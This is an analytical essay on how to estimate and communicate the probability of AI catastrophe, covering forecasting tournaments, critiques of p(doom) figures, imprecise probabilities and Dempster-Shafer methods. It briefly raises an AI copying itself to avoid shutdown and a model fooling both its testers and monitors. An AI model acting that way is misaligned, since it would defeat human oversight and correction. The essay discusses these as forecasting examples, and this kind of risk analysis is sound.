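The participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and none of the questions was about extinction. The results were also mixed near the ends of the scale, where most estimates of AI catastrophe lie. Rounding forecasts below about 14% or above 86% to seven equal bands slightly improved the typical result for the whole group, but made the superforecasters' results clearly worse. So the choice between 2% and 5% may contain little information when an ordinary person makes it, and much more when a superforecaster does. Friedman and colleagues found that practice and an hour of training predicted who could make such fine distinctions, while education and skill with numbers hardly did.

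### Numbers in the hands of officials

Intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers make guesses look scientific. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had tried out percentages in 1976, told its analysts in January 2015 that it "does not condone" using them to express likelihood. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether this worry was justified by giving invented cases to 407 national security officials, most of them military officers. In one case, ISIS was holding three American aid workers in Syria, and the officials had to decide whether to back a rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, and others read that there was a 65% chance they were there.

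In a group of 199 officials, those who saw numbers were less keen to act than those who saw words, whereas false confidence would have made them keener. Average support for the raid, on a scale of one to seven, was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials considered the raid, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces, and numbers made no clear difference to their support for acting across the three cases. In a parallel test, numbers made members of the public more cautious, as they had the first group.

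It is unclear why numbers had this effect. They may have made people think harder about the risks, or people may have disliked basing a decision on a number. It is also not obvious what caution would mean for AI, where the proposed action could be a ban on superintelligence or the release of a more powerful model.

People were less accurate with numbers when they had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, participants judged the chances that statements were true, for instance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages made errors about 14% larger than those who chose among seven phrases, because they gave too many answers near 0% and 100%. The gap was between 6% and 11% when the phrases were converted into numbers in other ways. The weakest estimators mainly accounted for the gap, and the better half did about equally well with percentages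 or phrases. Training may help the weaker estimators. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of instruction significantly improved their judgments.

An agency that bans percentages therefore stops its worst estimators from giving misleading numbers, but it also loses some of what its best estimators know. Forecasters have been trying for several years to answer the separate question of whether anyone has such knowledge about AI catastrophe.

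### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The largest early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate. According to the organisers' *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. These figures predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended.

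Forecasters within each group disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The participants had months to argue and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. Not all skilled forecasters gave low estimates. A reader's comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites a 25% estimate from 13 members of Samotsvety, another forecasting group. However, that estimate was for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, which people might survive.

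In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, examine each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that their views changed very little. The two groups were much closer on the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would lead to extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time. A good part of the dispute was therefore about when disaster might come. Sceptics who deny that AI will kill everyone this century may still think it a grave danger in later ones.

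The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They were about equally accurate across all the questions, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. People who did well on these questions had much the same views about long-term risks as people who did badly, so the results do not show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

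The institute now runs regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered for two versions of the future. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers:

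| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional, so anyone who wants a single figure must decide how likely each future is. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would get about 6% by 2100. The gap between the rows reflects the experts' belief that faster progress means more danger. If they are right, the superforecasters' surprise at the pace of AI is some reason to raise their older forecast of 0.38%, though it doesn't indicate by how much.

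The panel agreed more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In 2022, superforecasters had been the less worried group about extinction, but they gave the highest median here.

Forecasts that define catastrophe differently can look like differences of opinion. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. That looks far more alarming than the panel's 1% for the same year, but the study's definition of catastrophe included anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilisation-scale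 damage to democracy or privacy, so a large enough cyberattack would qualify even if it killed nobody.

AI systems have started making such forecasts too. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters ranging from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Tim Harford reported in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

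By November 2026 the best AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier they had done much worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. Governments care most about conditional questions because they want to know how much a law would reduce the danger. Nobody has yet shown that skill at either kind of question carries over to forecasting extinction.

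### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. They made this argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024, and republished it in October 2026 because they saw p(doom) driving public debate more than ever. Their argument starts from the principle that a democratic government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do. If its reason is a probability, it has to be able to explain where the probability came from. An adviser who says 10% but cannot explain the figure gives the government no justification to offer the company whose product it wants to ban.

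Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to base it on past cases. For car accidents, they say, the choice of reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have suggested comparing AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that caused mass deaths. But we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

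A forecaster can also work from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can estimate the frequency of large ones because they know how frequency falls as size increases. AI has no such law. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation the brain performs, but even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control the AI.

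That leaves personal judgment, which critics question because the answers in the 2022 tournament varied so widely. The AI experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Participants' written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Combining the answers helps when people make different mistakes, but perhaps not when they all make the same ones.

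Defenders of forecasting reply that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. As Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note, some writers hold that every event is in some way unique, depending on how one defines the class. Every election has new candidates, yet Tetlock's forecasters have done well on elections. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it is a matter of degree, and they don't object in general to giving unique events probabilities. But they think AI extinction has so little in common with past events that success with elections is no guide. The tournament found no connection between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, which fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because 38 questions over three years is a small test.

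Another reply is that the number itself matters less than how it changes over time. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, compared risk forecasts with surveys of inflation expectations. Economists have run these surveys since the 1960s, and changes in the answers show them how beliefs respond to events. This is a good reason to collect forecasts of AI risk. But a rise from 2% to 4% would show only that forecasters had become more worried, and they could all be worried for a bad reason.

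Before the tournament, its organisers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful estimates of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. One remedy is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so the forecasts can be scored before 2100. This method worked on questions about Covid-19 policy. Narayanan and Kapoor object that, for AI, participants could do well by repeating the last tournament's published medians, so estimates would converge without new evidence.

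### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

A track record might still show which forecasters to trust, even if they can't explain their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

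The answer is about a trillion with the Brier score and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for all others. When a one in a million event fails to happen, as it almost always will, F scores very nearly zero and G scores the logarithm of 0.99, or about −0.01. G incurs this small penalty on only about one event in a hundred.

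Averaged over all events, F's advantage is roughly 0.000025 points per forecast, while luck typically moves a single score by about 0.3. Luck's effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so if G's minimum is ε, the number of forecasts needed to detect F's advantage grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, these are a hundred million and a trillion.

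The result depends heavily on F and G forecasting different events. If they forecast the same ones, their scores are identical on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels out, so by a similar calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if researchers compared F and G only on events to which F gives less than 1%. AI forecasters could easily answer that many questions. The right test could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, provided the events happen often enough to count. Extinction does not, and someone who judges the odds of coups and plane crashes perfectly could still overestimate the risk of extinction from AI by a factor of 10,000.

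The opposite mistake is easy to detect under the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity and can never recover, which is consistent with Cromwell's rule against assigning zero probability to possible events. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of the range. If a forecaster thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally good estimates, the best report under the logarithmic score is the average of the two, about 0.5%, which is close to the top. But that average is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so reporting it is not an error.

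### Whether words are any safer

This is no reason to prefer "a meaningful risk" to "10%". Both need evidence, and Christiano has no more past cases to draw on for one than for the other. If an unexplained 10% is not enough for a government to justify a ban, neither is an unexplained "meaningful risk".

The critics also estimate probability, but in words. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. One reader objected in a comment that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can tell whether restrictions would add to it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of justification. That view is defensible, but it is not evidence that restrictions would increase the risk.

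Another comment describes a problem with numerical forecasts. Astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no comparable baseline, because companies routinely make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A p(doom) of 10% might assume normal safety work, heroic safety work or none. People often exchange such figures without stating the assumption, so two people who both say 10% may not agree. A speaker who says "not zero" also leaves the assumption out, and gives listeners less reason to ask about it.

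Listeners can also turn a number back into a vague impression. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that her p(doom) of 15% made her a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. They conclude that experts convert vague fears into numbers and policymakers convert them back, so everyone might as well skip the numbers. They called the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement "admirably blunt" for leaving them out, although they disagreed with it. But people noticed how differently Khan and her critics used the word "optimist" only because she gave a number.

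In the preface to the AI as Normal Technology reissue, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is generally good to quantify forecasts, and Narayanan advises the expert panel whose 2026 survey asked about AI catastrophe. The two want policymakers to realise that a p(doom), unlike nearly every other forecast policymakers see, does not come from a tested method, but they are not trying to stop people from forecasting. An analyst could meet much of their concern by giving the number, stating that analytic confidence in it is low, and explaining why.

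### Badges, publicity and blame

Critics also question who gives these estimates and why. Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. They also argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Surveys of either group would then overstate the danger. This is plausible, but superforecasters gave much lower estimates than AI experts in 2022, so people drawn to forecasting do not seem especially pessimistic. Selection could also lower the estimates, because researchers who think the danger is extreme may refuse to work on AI and so be missing from surveys of the field. Knowing who answered a survey gives readers a reason to adjust its estimate, but not enough information to determine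 the right one.

Harford suspects that many predictions are small talk or bids for attention. He worries that AI companies have drawn public attention away from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, and he asks whether people trade p(doom) estimates to start a serious conversation or to avoid one. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings may be partly a marketing strategy, and that panic can make people hand power to those who promise safety. She thinks the estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless", but that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

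Most of these complaints also apply to warnings without numbers. Coxon's resignation post drew an enormous audience without giving a percentage, and Hubinger gave one only in a reply. The Breakthrough Journal describes how people take such warnings from industry insiders either as proof of danger or as a ploy to slow down a costly race. People can draw either conclusion whether or not the warning includes a percentage.

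Numbers are also misreported as they spread. The article in The Irish Times turned Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" into a forecast for 2030 and credited it to a whistleblower. It then reassured readers that humanity had an almost 90% chance of reaching that year. Because the original figure and date are on record, anyone can look them up and correct the mistake.

The opposite charge is that people who refuse to give a number are protecting themselves. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser describe "elastic redefinition", in which an analyst says after the event that a vague phrase meant whatever now looks right. Gray's "fair chance" could have covered either result at the Bay of Pigs. "Not zero" is even more elastic, because the speaker can claim to have given a warning if AI causes a disaster and to have never predicted one if it doesn't. An executive who uses the phrase can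 appear candid about the danger without having to explain, as Hubinger's figure would require, why a company would keep building something with a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

This charge is fair against someone who has an estimate and conceals it, but less so against someone like Ibrahim, who says she would only be guessing. Giving a number also does not make anyone accountable for a forecast of extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If Hubinger's decade passes safely, a 10% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01 and a one-in-a-million forecast will get a score of almost zero, a difference too small to discredit anyone.

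People who give numbers can be held accountable on questions that are settled sooner than whether AI causes extinction. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance in mathematics by July 2025 at 2.3%. AI did so, which showed that they had badly misjudged it. If they had said only that they could not rule it out, they would have been right. Someone who will not estimate the chance of extinction can still estimate the chance that, within a year, an AI agent will copy itself to an outside computer to avoid being shut down.

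## Ranges, belief and plausibility as alternatives to one number

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, the philosopher Elga (2010) imagines a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics on such bags, so 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. One alternative is to give a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga thinks this is a mistake, but many philosophers and statisticians disagree. A range is one of several ways to put numbers on a risk without claiming to know its exact probability.

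### Sets of probabilities

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities that someone uses when the evidence does not support one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member gives an exact probability to every event and revises it by Bayes' theorem, and the committee as a whole holds only the views that all its members share. The lowest figure on the committee is the lower probability and the highest is the upper probability. If the members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at anything from 0.1% to 10%, they put the chance of no catastrophe at 90% to 99.9%. In general:

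upper P(X) = 1 − lower P(not X)

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended this approach from the 1970s on, thought that people can refuse to give a number without being confused about their own views. They may have looked at the evidence carefully and concluded that any exact figure would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Peter Walley, a statistician whose 1991 book made the term "imprecise probability" popular, thought the most important reason for using a range was a lack of information.

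Another philosopher, James Joyce, argued for ranges based on the weight of evidence behind an estimate, which intelligence analysts would report separately as analytic confidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another, which may be biased either way, has never been tossed. Someone limited to point estimates would probably give heads 50% for both coins. With ranges, a person can give 50% for the first and 0% to 100% for the second.

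The midpoint of both answers is 50%, so anyone who reports only the midpoint hides the difference. For AI risk, the ranges 4% to 6% and 0.01% to 9.99% both have a midpoint of 5%. An official given the narrow range could plan for a risk of about one in 20, whereas the wide one leaves open whether the risk is one in ten or one in 10,000. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar contrast. It favours quantifying uncertainty in general, but argues that a p(doom) of 15% is a different kind of number from the probability that a bridge will collapse.

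Ranges can also explain choices that no single set of odds can. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. Yet many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. Someone who gives blue a probability range of 0 to 2/3, and dislikes unknown odds, can make both choices consistently.

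Sometimes a range follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a company tests its AI models before release and monitors them afterwards, and that each safeguard has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 25%. If a model that can fool the testers can always fool the monitors too, the chance is 50%. If each safeguard catches exactly what the other misses, it is zero. When nobody knows how two events X and Y are related, the evidence supports only these bounds:

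max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model that treats the obstacles to an AI disaster as layers. Grossi argues that, for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relationships between the layers make disaster more probable than it first appears.

A range can also represent a real committee, such as the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose median didn't show how widely they disagreed. Averaging can also produce an opinion that nobody holds. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both think the events are independent. Their average probability for both events happening is 5/18. Their average for each event on its own is 1/2, which would make the chance of both 1/4 if the events were independent. The averages therefore imply that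 the events are connected, although neither expert thinks so.

### When evidence does not narrow the range

A range that starts wide may stay wide whatever people learn. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A committee whose members hold every possible view about the bias sees 1,000 tosses, 500 of them heads. Each member moves towards 50%, but some began with such extreme and stubborn views that they hardly move. The committee's range for the chance of heads on the next toss still covers everything between 0% and 100%, although most people would now be confident that the coin is close to fair.

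Joyce accepts this. In his view, someone who knows nothing about a coin also knows nothing about how its tosses should change their mind. Walley thought total ignorance was rather trivial and not much use in practice, but that people who start with slightly less extreme ranges can learn perfectly well.

Starting with a narrower range does not solve the problem. Suppose that every member must begin between 10% and 90%. One could begin at 80% with as much conviction as if a million earlier tosses had produced 800,000 heads. Seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would move this member only to 79.97%, and others could be even more stubborn. Vallinder proves that the committee's range will always include its whole starting range. Limiting how stubborn members can be would solve the problem. If no member could begin with more conviction than ten tosses would justify, the range after 1,000 tosses would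 run from about 49.6% to 50.4%. But somebody has to choose that limit without evidence, and Joyce wanted ranges so that people would not have to go beyond their evidence.

The problem is milder when people agree about how strong the evidence is. Suppose a committee's estimates of an AI threat range from 0.1% to 10%, and it then sees evidence that is ten times more likely if the threat is real than if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the lowest estimate rises to about 1% and the highest to about 53%. The committee is now more worried, but its members are further apart in percentage points. A full range from 0% to 100% would not have moved. In the real debate, people also disagree about how strong the evidence is, as LeCun and Christiano did over the break-in at Hugging Face.

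New information can turn an exact probability into a wide range, an effect known as dilation. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, a friend writes a statement you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the chance of heads is exactly 50%. The coin then lands with the statement face up. It has landed heads only if the statement is true, so your probability for heads must now match your probability for the statement, which is anything from 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. White thinks this shows a problem with imprecise probabilities. Defenders reply that each member of the committee has reasoned correctly, and that members who disagree about the statement ought to disagree about the coin.

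### Choosing and scoring with a range

A range may also fail to identify a best option. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of disaster is above 2%. A committee whose members' estimates run from 3% to 10% would support it unanimously, without having to agree on a number. If the estimates ran from 0.1% to 10%, the members would split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a merit, because the evidence leaves the matter open. But a minister still has to decide, and will need a further rule when the committee is split.

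Elga argues that rules for choosing with ranges either permit foolish choices or defeat the purpose of having a range. Suppose your range for rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%, and someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. The first costs you $10 if it rains and pays you $15 if it doesn't. The second pays you $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it doesn't. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. But each bet looks good at one end of your range and bad at the other, so many of these rules would let you turn down both and miss the $5.

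A stricter rule, such as always betting as if the midpoint were your probability, would prevent this. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to you. But anyone who thinks the evidence cannot justify a probability of exactly 45% should find that price just as arbitrary.

Other philosophers found a rule for ranges that forbids turning down both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum, though critics say the rule gives odd results elsewhere. One can also defend ranges as an honest description of what someone believes, even if they make some sequences of choices awkward. Governments seldom face a pair of bets with a guaranteed profit, but they make decisions one after another, and two refusals that each look sensible can add up to a bad policy.

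Ranges are also harder to grade. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they really think. The Brier score is strictly proper for single probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Forecasters who give ranges may therefore score better by misreporting them, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to use forecasts to hold experts to account.

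### One number and how far it might move

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposes keeping the single number and adding how much it might change. A forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 should report 0.37 and add, for instance, that another hour's thought would probably raise or lower it by a factor of two. Replacing it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" loses information.

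This captures much of the difference between Joyce's two coins. Someone who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely gives the untested coin a 50% chance of heads, and raises this to 67% after seeing one head. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the same person's estimate would also be 50%, but it would be far more resilient, since one more head would raise it only to about 50.5%.

Knowing how resilient an estimate of AI risk is would help officials decide whether to pay for more research. Suppose two researchers both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One expects no feasible test to change that. The other thinks a year of tests has a one in six chance of raising the estimate to 50% and a five in six chance of lowering it to 2%. These results average 10%, as they should, because a forecaster who expected the tests to raise the estimate on average ought to raise it already. If the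 second researcher is right, the tests are probably worth waiting for.

But "another hour's thought" is a poor measure here, because someone who has argued about AI risk for ten years may not change their estimate after another hour and may still know very little. A more useful statement would specify what evidence would move the estimate, and how far. Resilience also gives no reason to prefer betting on the coin with the record, since both bets have the same expected value. People who think that preference is reasonable still need something like a range.

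### The die with three unseen faces

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, recommends another way of separating what experts know from what they don't. The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory. The brief introduces it with the example of a six-sided die. People have seen only three of the faces, one with a star and two blank. Each of the other three could be either.

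The theory's main measure is Belief, the weight of the evidence for a claim. Only one face in six definitely has a star, so the Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the weight of the evidence against the claim. Two faces are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A person who is asked for the probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

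Lohn also gives an example using characters from the board game Cluedo. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her accusation justifies a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt, but not a Belief of 0.2 in his innocence. If she is unreliable, her accusation isn't evidence either way, and he may still be guilty. His guilt therefore has a Plausibility of 1 until somebody produces evidence in his favour.

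For the die, Belief and Plausibility are the lower and upper probabilities, since the number of stars must be between one and four. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, any set of Beliefs that follows the theory's rules matches the lower bounds of some set of probabilities. Dempster-Shafer theory is distinctive mainly in how it combines evidence from different sources.

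To apply the theory to AI, Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one:

[C, N, I]

C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N the certainty that there won't, and I the expert's ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I, or 1 − N. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The brief calculates probability from the evidence on each side and leaves the ignorance out:

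P = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability. For example, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25. An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. An expert with the second has almost no evidence, but what little there is counts three to one against catastrophe. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second. A government might consult the first expert about how to act and the second about what research is needed.

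Experts can also give very different probabilities while having the same Belief. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate between sceptics and people worried about AI, the sceptics put the risk at 0.001 and the worried group at 0.25. The sceptics' triplet could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, but disagreed about how much evidence there was against it and how much was unknown.

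Nobody had asked the participants for their triplets, so Lohn made these up to show what is mathematically possible. The participants' written reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ. The worried group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. This may mean the two groups treated ignorance differently, but only asking them would show how.

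In these terms, "not zero" means only that the Plausibility of catastrophe is above zero, or that N is less than 1. The claim is compatible with a triplet that is nearly all ignorance, which Ibrahim might give, and with one that puts most of the weight on N, which LeCun would probably give.

### Combining two experts

Suppose that expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, and that neither admits to any ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, Lohn multiplies each part of one expert's view by each part of the other's:

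| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree on catastrophe in the top left cell and on its absence in the bottom right. They contradict each other in the other two cells, which add up to a conflict of 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.29, or 0.71. That gives a triplet of [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead. Its triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

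Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into a Belief of about 4% because it treats both as independent evidence against catastrophe. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem would if both had started at 50% and separate evidence had lowered their estimates to 15% and 20%. Two independent reasons to lower an estimate should lower it further than either would alone. But if the experts had started at 1% and separate evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of about 81%. Policymakers would therefore need to know where the experts started as well as their final estimates.

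The results also depend on what the analyst does with the rest of each expert's certainty. If A is 15% certain of catastrophe and knows nothing about the other 85%, A's triplet is [0.15, 0, 0.85]. An analyst might also accept that A is certain about both sides but consider A only 30% reliable. Multiplying A's certainties by 0.3 and counting the rest as ignorance gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7]. The brief works through these cases for the same pair of experts:

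| Treatment of the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| No ignorance | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |
| Ignorant about the rest | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |

Logarithmic pooling is meant for combining the opinions of experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. It produces something like an average, rather than counting each opinion as new evidence. Many AI experts have read the same papers and argued with the same people, so logarithmic pooling probably suits them better than the other rules.

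Belief ranges from 0.03 to 0.32 in the table, although the experts' original figures never change. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, but thinks AI risk researchers have paid too little attention to how they handle conflicting evidence. That criticism is fair, since anyone who averages p(doom) estimates has also chosen a rule for combining them, usually without defending it.

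### Problems with the numbers

Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when experts strongly disagree. Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic, gave the best-known example. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also allows a 1% chance of a tumour. The rule discards everything on which they conflict, and a tumour is the only diagnosis left, so its Belief becomes 1. Dempster's rule would likewise make extinction certain if one AI expert was 99% sure that progress would stall, another was 99% sure that it would bring lasting prosperity, and each left 1% for extinction. Yager's rule would give extinction a Belief of 0.0001 and count the rest as ignorance, which is much more sensible.

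The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, warned against assuming that Belief and Plausibility are always lower and upper limits on a probability. The combination of A and B shows why. Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both measures, and if these were limits, they would exclude the 15% and 20% that the experts gave. Pearl did like the theory's vocabulary, which he called "highly compatible with the way people summarize observations". People can use that vocabulary without trusting every calculation.

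The brief's formula for probability is also open to question. For the die, C / (C + N) gives 1/3 because it assumes that stars are as common on the unseen faces as on the visible ones. Someone who thought each unseen face was equally likely to be starred or blank would split the ignorance equally and get 1/6 + 1/4, or 5/12. The difference is larger for the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the brief's formula gives 0.25 and an equal split gives 0.499. If there is any evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, the formula gives a probability of 1, even for a triplet such as [0.01, 0, 0.99]. If the expert knows nothing at all, the formula divides zero by zero.

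Neither way of treating ignorance is correct in general. Which one is right for a die depends on how the unseen faces came to be hidden. For AI, it depends on whether future systems will resemble those people have already tested, and this is one of the main questions on which worried researchers and sceptics disagree.

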